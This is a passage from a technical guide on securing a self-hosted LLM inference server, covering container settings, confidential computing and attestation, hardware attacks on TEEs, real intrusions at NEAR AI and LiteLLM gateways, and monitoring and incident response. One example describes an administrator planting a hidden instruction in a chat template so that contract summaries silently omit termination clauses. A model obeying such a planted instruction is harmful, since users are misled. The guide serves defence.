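Synacktiv gives each user a separate slot in GPU memory. This is easy to understand, but the card has room for only four slots of about 126,000 tokens each, so a fifth user has to wait. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) presents a more elaborate defence that tracks each user's data through the GPU's calculations and encrypts some of it. It reduced the throughput of a vLLM-based server by up to 4.1% on an NVIDIA A800 card. That slowdown is acceptable for a service with many customers, but the system is still a research project, and the salt is enough for the example team.

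### A profile for the example deployment

The team could start vLLM on each GPU machine with these settings, written for Docker Compose, a tool for describing containers. They leave out the lines for the GPUs, the image and the startup command.

```
user: "1000:1000"
read_only: true
cap_drop: [ALL]
security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
shm_size: "16gb"
tmpfs: ["/tmp:size=8g,exec"]
volumes: ["/srv/model:/model:ro"]
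networks: [gateway, gpu-link]
```

Docker's system-call filter is on by default. The team turns on user namespaces in Docker's own settings and directs vLLM's caches to `/tmp`. The `NVIDIA_DRIVER_CAPABILITIES` setting should list only `compute` and `utility`, since the server doesn't need the driver's graphics and video functions. If vLLM fails to start, the team should find the missing permission rather than use Docker's `privileged` option, which would clear the error but remove most of the protection.

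The two machines should run only the inference server and the programs needed to maintain it, so that an attacker who escapes from the container finds no other department's data on the host. But the attacker could change the host's firewall, so the limits on outgoing traffic belong on a separate router or switch. The attacker could also reach the second GPU machine over the cable, so the team should treat both machines as compromised if either is.

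This arrangement is enough while all the users are employees with similar access and all the models have passed the loader policy. A separate machine is better if outside customers can run their own code, if the company wants to try a model whose Python files nobody has reviewed, or if some data, such as medical records, must stay protected even when the main server is compromised.

Splitting the pair would greatly reduce the example team's capacity. Together, the four GPUs have room for about 68 conversations of 8,000 tokens, but each machine would have room for only seven if it served the 140 GB model alone. A four-bit copy of the model would raise that to about 47 per machine, so the team could keep two trust levels on its existing hardware if it accepts the copy's somewhat lower quality. Each machine could then also do without the cable, and its container could use a Unix socket instead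 of a network.

For untrusted models that people need only occasionally, a rented GPU machine without company data is cheaper than a third server. The team can delete the machine after each test. If the provider places several customers on one host, KBY Technologies suggests asking the provider in writing how it isolates customers from the driver and how quickly it installs driver updates.

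## Confidential computing and remote attestation

Containers and virtual machines protect a host from the programs that run on it. A team that rents GPU machines also needs to protect its programs from the host, because whoever controls the host can normally read their memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that this memory holds the prompts, the answers and the model's weights in readable form. An administrator at the cloud provider or an intruder who has taken over the host could read them.

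Confidential computing deals with this by running the software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's operator and host software can't read. On current servers this is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor maker secures it and the customer controls the data. The customer therefore still has to trust the processor maker, and the GPU maker too. NVIDIA's part of the system is proprietary, complex and hard to inspect, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

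### From startup to the release of a key

Suppose a company wants to run its fine-tuned model on a rented machine with an Intel processor and four NVIDIA GPUs. It encrypts the 140 GB of weights, uploads them, and keeps the decryption key on a server in its office.

1. The host creates a confidential VM. It could load anything into the VM, so Intel's firmware hashes the initial contents and stores the result, the launch measurement, out of the host's reach.
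2. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the host never has.
3. The host assigns the GPUs to the VM, which asks each one for a signed report on its firmware and settings. If the reports are in order, the VM and the GPUs encrypt everything they exchange. The GPUs also encrypt the data they send one another.
4. The VM creates a key pair and requests a report from the processor. The report contains the launch measurement, the firmware version and a digest of the VM's public key. Its signature traces back to Intel.
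5. The company's key server checks the signatures on the processor's and GPUs' reports and compares the measurements with a list of expected values. It also looks for a random number that it sent a moment earlier, so that the host can't reuse an old report.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the VM's public key and sends it. The VM then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. If anything differs, the key server sends nothing.

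Steps 4 and 5 are remote attestation. An employee's client can protect a prompt the same way, by checking the report and then encrypting the prompt for the VM. The encrypted connection has to end inside the VM, not at a gateway on an ordinary rented machine.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. None prevented a relay attack, in which the client checks a genuine server's report but encrypts its data for a compromised machine. The problem arises because attestation checks which software is running but not where the server is. It affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among others.

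### What the report has to cover

A launch measurement covers what was in the VM when it started, typically the firmware, operating system and a startup program. The container image and the model are loaded later. To include them, the team can put the digests of the image and the signed model manifest in the startup program's configuration, and make sure the measurement covers that configuration. The startup program then rejects any image or model that doesn't match, so the processor's signature indirectly covers every file the team has pinned.

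It is easy to leave the model out of the attestation measurement by mistake. Suppose a legal department rents a machine to summarise contracts with a public model. Because the weights are not secret, it leaves the model folder unencrypted on the provider's disk. The measurement covers the operating system, the vLLM image and the command that loads whatever is in `/model`, but not the files in that folder.

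An administrator at the provider edits the chat template in that folder, adding a hidden instruction to leave termination clauses out of every summary. The VM starts, the launch measurement matches, and the GPUs are genuine. The report doesn't cover the template, so the key server detects no problem. The contracts stay confidential, but the summaries omit the termination clauses. If `trust_remote_code` were on, the administrator could also add Python code to the folder, and that code would run inside the protected VM, where it could read the contracts.

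The startup program should therefore check the folder against the manifest. Mounting the folder read-only is enough on a trusted host, but not here, because the provider controls the disk and can change a file after the check. The VM can copy the whole model into its protected memory before checking it, or use dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a tree of digests whenever it reads the block. *PAL*M* (2026) goes further, using a TDX machine with an H100 GPU to attest properties of the model itself.

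A verifier can learn little from even a complete measurement until someone connects it to software that people have reviewed. Outsiders can rarely rebuild an image bit for bit, so most teams will have to rely on the builder's signed provenance.

Each security upgrade also requires adding a new measurement to the list of expected values and, soon afterwards, removing the old one. If the measurement for vLLM 0.14.0 stays on the list, a dishonest operator can start that version, pass attestation and then break in through one of its published flaws.

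### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown from confidential computing on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each test on the same disks and GPUs, once in a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode and once without either protection.

| Model | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, quantised | 1 | SGLang with patches | Median 1.2%, at most 6.5% |
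| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 4 | SGLang with patches | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 8 | SGLang with patches | About 3% |

The calculations on the GPU ran at almost full speed, but communication caused a delay because each command from the CPU to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. Standard vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step, which produced one token per conversation. This added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. With eight conversations at once, vLLM's output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

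Two changes remove most of this slowdown. First, the server can record a long series of commands as a CUDA graph and start them all with one command, which cut the slowdown from 141% to 4% in a synthetic test. Second, the patches move SGLang's copying of new tokens to the CPU onto a separate thread, so the GPU can start on the next token during the copy. SGLang normally overlaps these steps, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait. Standard releases did not yet include the second change when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests, so a team should check for it before planning for a 3% loss.

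The loss is larger for short answers. With 1,024-token prompts and eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers, because the GPUs exchange far more data while processing a prompt than while generating a token. An office chat service with 300-token answers is much closer to the 256-token case. A team would need about 16% more GPU time to make up a 14% loss.

Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, but others have found similar performance losses. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured losses of 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs, which shrank as the inputs and batches grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200.

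Loading a model also takes longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted link to the GPU carried 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. At that speed, copying 35 GB to each GPU would take 10 seconds instead of under one. The delay hardly matters for a server that restarts once a week, but it matters more for a service that keeps switching models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study in which model swapping was slower in confidential mode.

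These figures don't cover a model split between two machines. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so the data must pass through both machines' CPUs. The team would also have to add encryption inside both VMs, or the operator could read intermediate results as they travel between the machines. Renting a single machine with four GPUs avoids both problems.

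### Attacks with access to the hardware

The processor's memory is on separate modules, and somebody who can open the server can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. In *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, the interposer read memory traffic without changing it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built it with second-hand equipment for under $1,000, but they also needed control of the server's operating system.

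The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. When the processor signs an attestation report, it repeatedly fetches entries from a table, and a secret number determines which ones. The researchers worked out the ciphertext for each entry and then watched which ones the processor fetched. With a table of 16 entries, each fetch would reveal four bits, so 64 fetches would reveal a 256-bit secret. The researchers recovered one of Intel's attestation keys by observing a single signature.

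With that key, the researchers could sign a false TDX attestation report for any software on any machine. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation report from another computer as their own. A chat program for a language model then passed every attestation check while running without protection.

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, alters the contents of memory instead of eavesdropping. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, list $159 of parts for an interposer that takes minutes to install. After this one-time physical access, the attacker works entirely through the host's software. The interposer makes the memory module silently discard selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't reveal this because old data still decrypts correctly.

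To exploit DDRop, an attacker starts a VM containing a backdoor and uses the dropped writes to access the record of the VM's launch measurement. The attacker replaces the measurement with that of approved software, and the processor signs it. In the example above, the company's key server would then send the key for the weights to the attacker's VM. In TDX's default mode, the attacker can also read other customers' VMs this way. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated this only in the default mode. A stronger optional mode doesn't prevent the attacker from forging the measurement.

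Some attacks on AMD's processors need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) explains how a malicious host can change the routing inside the chip while AMD's security processor is setting up the table that protects each VM's memory. The security processor then writes to a device the attacker controls, and its checks succeed even though the real table has not been set up. The host can then read and change a VM's memory or forge its attestation report. *SKYFALL* recovers VM data left in the processor's cache. The Hacker News covers both attacks in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

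| Attack | Year | What the attacker needs | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | $50 interposer, older DDR4 memory | Reads and changes protected memory |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Interposer under $1,000, control of the host | Forges Intel reports |
| DDRop | 2026 | $159 interposer, one short visit, control of the host | Forges measurements in Intel reports |
| Mior | 2026 | Control of an AMD host | Changes VM memory and forges reports |
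| Skyfall | 2026 | Control of an AMD host | Reads VM data |

Attestation reports include the firmware version so that a verifier can reject machines without the latest fixes. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP processors, sold as EPYC Milan, derive their signing keys. A verifier can no longer trust the version number in a report from one of these processors, so it should reject the whole generation.

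The manufacturers don't think their products need to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. SecurityWeek reports that both had given the same answer about Battering RAM. NVIDIA acknowledged the TEE.fail attack, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors.

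This position is defensible for a large data centre with guards, cameras and locked racks. But customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, whose employees have keys to the racks. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government.

The best available remedy is to check where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches that some services are adopting. One requires proof that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, and the other releases secrets only to individual processors on an approved list. Both again require some trust in whoever physically secures the building.

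### The NEAR AI intrusion

NEAR AI sells access to open models that run in TEEs. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026), dated 9 November, describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one inference server. On 8 November the intruder could have observed the requests that the server was processing, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI does not say whether the intruder read any of them.

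From that server, the intruder reached other parts of the company's infrastructure:

- An internal system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already retired, gave up the account details of about 100 users. These were names, email addresses and, for some, plan and balance information. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had read stored conversations or uploaded files.
- The intruder got into 18 AI agents on an older system outside the TEE and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs.
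- Logs exposed the API keys of two cloud customers.

NEAR AI ended all active sessions, revoked administrative credentials and the two customers' keys, and replaced the agents' tokens. It took Private Chat offline, patched SGLang on every inference server and later replaced its remaining credentials. It also reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests the maintainers may not have known about it.

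The hardware kept the host out of the VM's memory, as its makers promise, but SGLang was inside the VM and had to read the prompts to answer them. Code that an intruder runs through SGLang can read them too, because the processor decrypts memory for whatever is running in the VM. Attestation would not have detected the intrusion, because a launch measurement describes what the VM contained when it started, and the intruder took over the approved software after that. A customer who requested a new attestation report during the intrusion would probably have received a valid one.

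NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and settings of its confidential service so that customers can verify what is running. They could have confirmed that it was running a vulnerable version of SGLang if the flaw had been known. The company says it now examines the inference software and the services around it as rigorously as the TEE.

The damage outside the server had little to do with confidential computing. NEAR AI does not explain how the intruder moved between systems, but separate credentials for each service and a firewall around the inference servers are the usual ways to make that harder. Deleting the retired product's user data would have prevented the intruder from reaching those 100 accounts.

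### Who should pay for it

A team that rents machines gains the most from confidential computing. If an intruder breaks out of another customer's container and takes over the host, the team's prompts and weights should stay unreadable, unless the intruder also has an attack such as Mior. To read them, a dishonest employee of the provider would have to tamper with a server in a guarded building. That protection is worth losing 3% to 14% of throughput for medical records or contracts, but probably not for a public model that answers harmless questions.

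Confidential computing gives less protection to a developer who installs valuable weights at a customer's site, even though the developer needs it more there. The customer owns the server, has plenty of time to open it and needs to spend only $159 on parts for an attack, while the weights may have cost millions to train. Confidential computing still stops a curious administrator from copying the files. To protect the weights from a determined customer, the developer should insist on a data centre run by a third party and release the key only to listed processors there.

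Confidential computing protects a workload from whoever operates the hardware, and the example team operates its own. The team might gain some protection from an intruder who controls the host, but its server is split between two machines, the arrangement that confidential computing supports least well. Its GPUs may not support it, because NVIDIA introduced the mode with the H100 and the older 80 GB A100 lacks it. The team would do better to spend the time on faster upgrades and a stricter firewall. The case for confidential computing is stronger if an outside contractor administers the machines and must not see the data, since the team is then in much the same position as one that rents its hardware.

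## Monitoring and incident response

The NEAR AI intruder took over approved software after it had started. Neither signatures nor attestation can detect this kind of takeover, so the team also has to monitor the running server and decide in advance what to do when something looks wrong.

### Running the server as a production system

Inference servers often begin as experiments and are still run that way after employees start to depend on them. The example team should treat its server like the company's payroll database. One named person should be responsible for it, and whoever is on duty should be able to stop the service at any hour without asking permission.

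The team keeps an inventory of the gateway and both GPU machines, with the digests of the container image and model manifest, the lockfile, the driver version and the addresses where each program listens. The inventory also lists every credential each machine can read and where to revoke it, because this information is tedious to compile during an attack. All changes to the deployment go through a reviewed repository, so a new digest with no matching entry in the repository is suspicious.

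The machines should send each log entry straight to a separate log server, using an account that can only add entries. An intruder can still stop a machine from sending entries, so the log server should raise an alarm if it receives none from a machine for a few minutes.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends rehearsing the response, including isolation, credential replacement, log analysis and checks of every service the gateway could reach. An afternoon's exercise may reveal that only one employee knows how to revoke a certain key. The intruder at the internet service provider described earlier reached three servers in 13 minutes, so an alarm has to wake somebody or isolate the machine automatically.

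### Official guidance and binding duties

The official advice that best fits the example team is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), which the US National Security Agency led and agencies in the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand co-signed. It is for organisations that run other developers' models on their own premises or in a private cloud. It recommends that the person accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity also be accountable for its AI systems. It also advises operators to keep the digests of each release in a secure vault, be able to cut all inbound connections in a major incident, and be ready to return quickly to the last known good version.

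Later US documents are less complete or have a different audience. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' current term for advanced AI. The practices are mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. They deal with agents that act without instructions, so their definition of an incident excludes an outsider's break-in at a gateway. The sequence is still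 useful to the example team, especially the advice to verify containment before resuming work.

NIST also has a general guide to incident response, SP 800-61. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), updating that guide and working on evidence collection were still future tasks in November. In statements that autumn, the UK's NCSC asked organisations to revisit their risk assessments and follow standard good practice.

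This guidance is voluntary for private companies, whose binding duties come from data-protection law, their contracts and the rules of their industry. UK law, for example, requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. US federal civilian agencies must fix flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that CISA added a LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to that list in June 2026.

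### Signals and false alarms

Several signals of unusual activity are clearer on an inference server than on an office computer, because the server does much the same thing all day while an office computer runs many different programs.

| Signal | Why it stands out | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New child process or shell | vLLM starts its workers at launch and shouldn't need a shell while answering chats | Compiling GPU code at startup; a gateway's database helper |
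| Outgoing connection to an unknown address | The GPU machines contact only a few internal systems | A gateway updating its price list |
| GPU load without matching requests | Nearly all GPU work should belong to a logged request | Loading a model; a cancelled request that keeps running |
| Changed digest of a running image or the weights | Digests change only when the team changes a pin | An approved upgrade that nobody recorded |
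| Call to an administrative endpoint | Chat clients need only two addresses | An administrator's test; the company's own vulnerability scan |
| Unusual token use for one key | Most people and programs have fairly steady habits | A new batch job; a caching bug |

Some of these false alarms have already happened or can result from the software's normal behavior. According to LiteLLM's incident reports, the gateway normally runs a database engine as a child process and reloads a price list from the project's public repository. In July 2026, a bug in two LiteLLM releases broke prompt caching for some customers and raised their daily spending two- to threefold for the same usage, which could easily look like a stolen key. Security Arsenal publishes a detection rule for shells started by LiteLLM but warns that legitimate tools can trigger it, so each team has to learn what is normal on its own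 gateway.

To monitor GPU load, the team can compare each GPU's power draw with the number of requests in progress. Power draw is a better measure than the usual "utilisation" figure, because a GPU waiting for data from another can show 100% utilisation while doing little work. If the GPUs draw near their maximum power at night while the gateway has no requests in progress, something else is probably running on them.

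Combining signals greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose two signals each give a false alarm in one hour out of 200, or about once every eight days. If they are independent, both will do so in the same hour only once in 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years. They aren't fully independent, though. An upgrade can start new processes, open connections and change a digest at once, so the team should announce upgrades to whoever watches the alarms. The team should still investigate a shell running under vLLM immediately, even if no other signal appears.

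### The intrusion at a LiteLLM gateway

In August, Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI systems. Attackers probably entered the gateway by combining two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 let a logged-in user run commands through a function that tests connections to tools over MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. CVE-2026-48710 let a caller bypass the login in some configurations. LiteLLM fixed the bypass in version 1.84.0, so a team that had upgraded only to 1.83.9 to fix the flaws Check Point published could still be exposed.

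| What the attacker did | Signal that would have shown it |
|---|---|
| Ran a command through the gateway | A call to the test endpoint, then a new child process |
| Read provider keys, the gateway's master key and the database password from environment variables, and sent them out | Python or a shell started by the gateway; an unknown outgoing connection |
| Downloaded a program disguised as a system service | Another unknown connection; a program running from a temporary folder |
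| Prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining and removed rival miners | Processor load without matching requests |
| Copied model settings and users' virtual keys from the database | A new program connecting to the database; an unknown outgoing connection |
| Added a login key and hidden programs that restarted themselves | Changed system files; regular calls to an outside address |

The new child process was the earliest strong signal, and Microsoft suggests starting the search there. But the attacker's first observed action was stealing the keys, so even a fast alarm might have come too late to protect them. A strict list of permitted outgoing connections would have been more likely to keep the keys from getting out. Removing one download tool from the container would not have been enough, because the attacker's code tried three in turn to send the keys out.

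An alarm on GPU load would probably have missed the mining, because the attacker tuned the machine for RandomX, a mining algorithm designed for CPUs. The team should also monitor CPU load, particularly on the gateway, which may not have a GPU. The theft from the database would also have been easy to miss, because the gateway routinely connects to its database. This connection was unusual because a newly started Python process made it.

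In another of the break-ins, the attacker edited application files inside the running container of a RAGFlow server, which answers questions from a company's documents. The edited code copied each new provider key that a user entered. Checking the image's digest would not have revealed the edits, because they were in the container's writable layer and left the image unchanged. Docker can list the files that differ from the image, and a read-only file system would have blocked the edits. Several days before the attacker ran code on the server, it had contacted an address commonly used to test for vulnerabilities, so an alarm on outgoing connections could have warned the owner then.

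Wiz saw attackers use the same LiteLLM test function on its honeypots, decoy servers that record what intruders do. Their code started a miner and then returned a valid reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed. It also deleted the miner's files while the miner kept running. A later disk scan would have found little, but a record of which program started which would have shown the miner.

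### Theft of model access

Attackers also use models without authorization, which is known as LLMjacking. Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on honeypots in 40 days from December 2025, and traced part of the activity to a marketplace that resold access. That averages about 875 sessions a day, although Techzine reports 972. Many sessions only look for open servers, so neither figure measures successful thefts.

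A smaller honeypot study suggests that few visitors to an exposed server go on to attack it, though a single attacker can compromise it. According to OffSeq, a decoy MCP server attracted about 1,000 sources between May and July 2026, and 24 of them actively exploited it. The decoy held credentials for a live Amazon cloud account. Three of those credentials were later used in the account, two of them to run AI models.

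Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes groups that used exposed servers as free, anonymous computing for their own AI workloads. Other attackers still prefer to mine cryptocurrency. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reports a June 2026 case in which the security company Darktrace found a cryptocurrency miner on a LiteLLM machine that had access to Amazon's AI models. An expert told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the method was an ordinary cloud intrusion.

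Attackers start exploiting flaws soon after they become known. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that Zenity's decoys received hundreds of attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw on the day the patch came out. SC Media reports that attackers exploited another within 36 hours of disclosure. A three-day waiting period for new packages would have been too long in both cases, so urgent gateway fixes need the exception described earlier.

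Alarms on token use have to cover the total as well as each key. Suppose 60 employees each use 40,000 tokens a day, and each key's alarm goes off at ten times that amount. A thief who uses 2 million tokens a day on one key would trigger its alarm in about five hours. But a thief who has copied all 60 keys from the gateway's database could use almost 24 million tokens a day without triggering any alarm. The company's normal total is 2.4 million, so an alarm set at twice that total would go off within hours.

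Wiz also saw a simpler early sign of an attack. Before deciding how to exploit a gateway, attackers sent a short request asking the model for its name, often using LiteLLM's well-known default master key. The team should replace that key before first starting the gateway and set an alarm for any attempt to use the default key.

### Keeping prompts for an investigation

After a break-in, investigators want to know what the attacker asked the model and whose prompts the attacker could read. NSA and partner agencies recommend logging inputs and outputs. But a log of every prompt is also valuable to attackers, and employees may not expect colleagues to read their questions about an illness or a grievance. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could copy callers' API keys into spending logs and monitoring data, where administrators could read them. The team should therefore check what its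 logs contain and who can open them.

Most investigations can begin without the text of prompts and responses. For each request, the gateway can record the time, the account, an identifier for the key, the endpoint, the model's manifest digest and the number of input and output tokens. At 500 bytes per entry and 10,000 requests a day, a year of these records takes less than 2 GB. They are still personal data, because they show who used the service and when.

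The team has three ways to keep some evidence of the text itself:

- **Hashing.** The gateway stores a digest of each prompt, which lets an investigator find every account that sent a known malicious prompt. An ordinary digest lets someone guess short prompts and check the guesses, so the gateway should compute an HMAC with a secret key kept elsewhere. Changing one character produces a different value, and an unknown prompt stays unknown.
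- **Sampling.** The gateway keeps the full text of, say, 1% of requests. If an attacker sends 50 requests, there is only about a 39% chance that the sample includes one. At 300 requests, the chance is 95%. Sampling shows general patterns of misuse but can't establish what happened in one conversation.
- **Short retention.** The gateway keeps every prompt, encrypted, for perhaps seven days. This gives the best evidence if the team notices the attack in time. In the second LiteLLM package attack, the intruder was inside for 11 days before publishing the malware, so a seven-day log would have lost the beginning.

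An office chat service could reasonably keep request records and HMACs for a year and the encrypted text for seven days, with two people required to open the text. After an incident, the team stops deleting anything relevant. NSA and partner agencies also recommend storing logs where nobody can alter them. The team can do this and still protect privacy by locking each file for its retention period and then deleting it. Medical or legal services may have to keep no text at all and accept that they will know less after a break-in.

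### Responding to a break-in

Suppose an alarm at 2:10 on a Sunday morning shows that vLLM has started a shell on the first GPU machine. The person on duty proceeds as follows:

1. **Isolate.** They block both GPU machines at the network switch, in both directions. The machines stay switched on. If the gateway might be affected too, they isolate it as well.
2. **Preserve evidence.** They copy the machine's memory, the list of processes and connections, the container's changed files and the logs, and record a digest of each copy. Copying 512 GB of memory at 1 GB per second takes about nine minutes. The copy contains prompts and keys, so it needs the same protection as the server.
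3. **Revoke credentials.** They use the inventory to cancel every key, password and certificate the affected machines could read.
4. **Rebuild.** They erase the machines, reinstall the operating system and driver, and start the container from a digest in the reviewed repository. If the pinned version contains the flaw the intruder used, the team first pins a fixed one.
5. **Verify the weights.** A clean system compares the model folder with the signed manifest, using a copy of the manifest from outside the affected machines.
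6. **Notify.** They tell the people affected, the regulator where the law requires it, and the software's maintainers if the flaw seems new.

Automatic restarts can destroy evidence. LiteLLM's incident reports describe Kubernetes killing and replacing gateways that had stopped answering health checks after a database failure. An isolated server may fail the same checks, so the team should turn off automatic restarts before blocking the server's network access. In a response guide on HackerNoon, the first step is to kill all LiteLLM containers, followed by replacing the credentials. This stops the malware quickly, but in Wiz's example it would also have erased the running miner, whose files were already gone from the disk.

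Responders should start revoking keys before all the evidence is safe, because criminals were testing stolen cloud logins within hours of the October package attack. One person should copy the memory while a second revokes the most valuable keys. Martin reports that LiteLLM advised affected users to change every password and access key the infected computer could reach. The new keys should go only onto rebuilt machines. On the RAGFlow server, an administrator who entered a replacement key before removing the attacker's code would have given the attacker that key too.

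The notice should also mention that an intruder inside vLLM could have altered the model's answers, so employees who used generated code or summaries during the break-in need to check that work. The request records show whom to contact.

Recorded digests shorten several of these steps. EconoTimes' *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (2026) reports that the malicious October release also went out as a container image under the tags "latest" and "main-stable". A company that had recorded image digests could search its records for the malicious digest in minutes, instead of having to work out when each machine last downloaded the tag. It could also rebuild without risking another download of the same malware.

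A signed manifest saves the most time when checking the weights. Eight processor cores can check the 140 GB against it in about 35 seconds if the disk is fast enough. Without a manifest, the team has to download the model again, which takes at least 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, and then establish that the new copy is the version it originally approved. If the team quantised or fine-tuned the model itself, there may be no outside copy to download, and it would have to repeat the work or trust files that an intruder might have changed.
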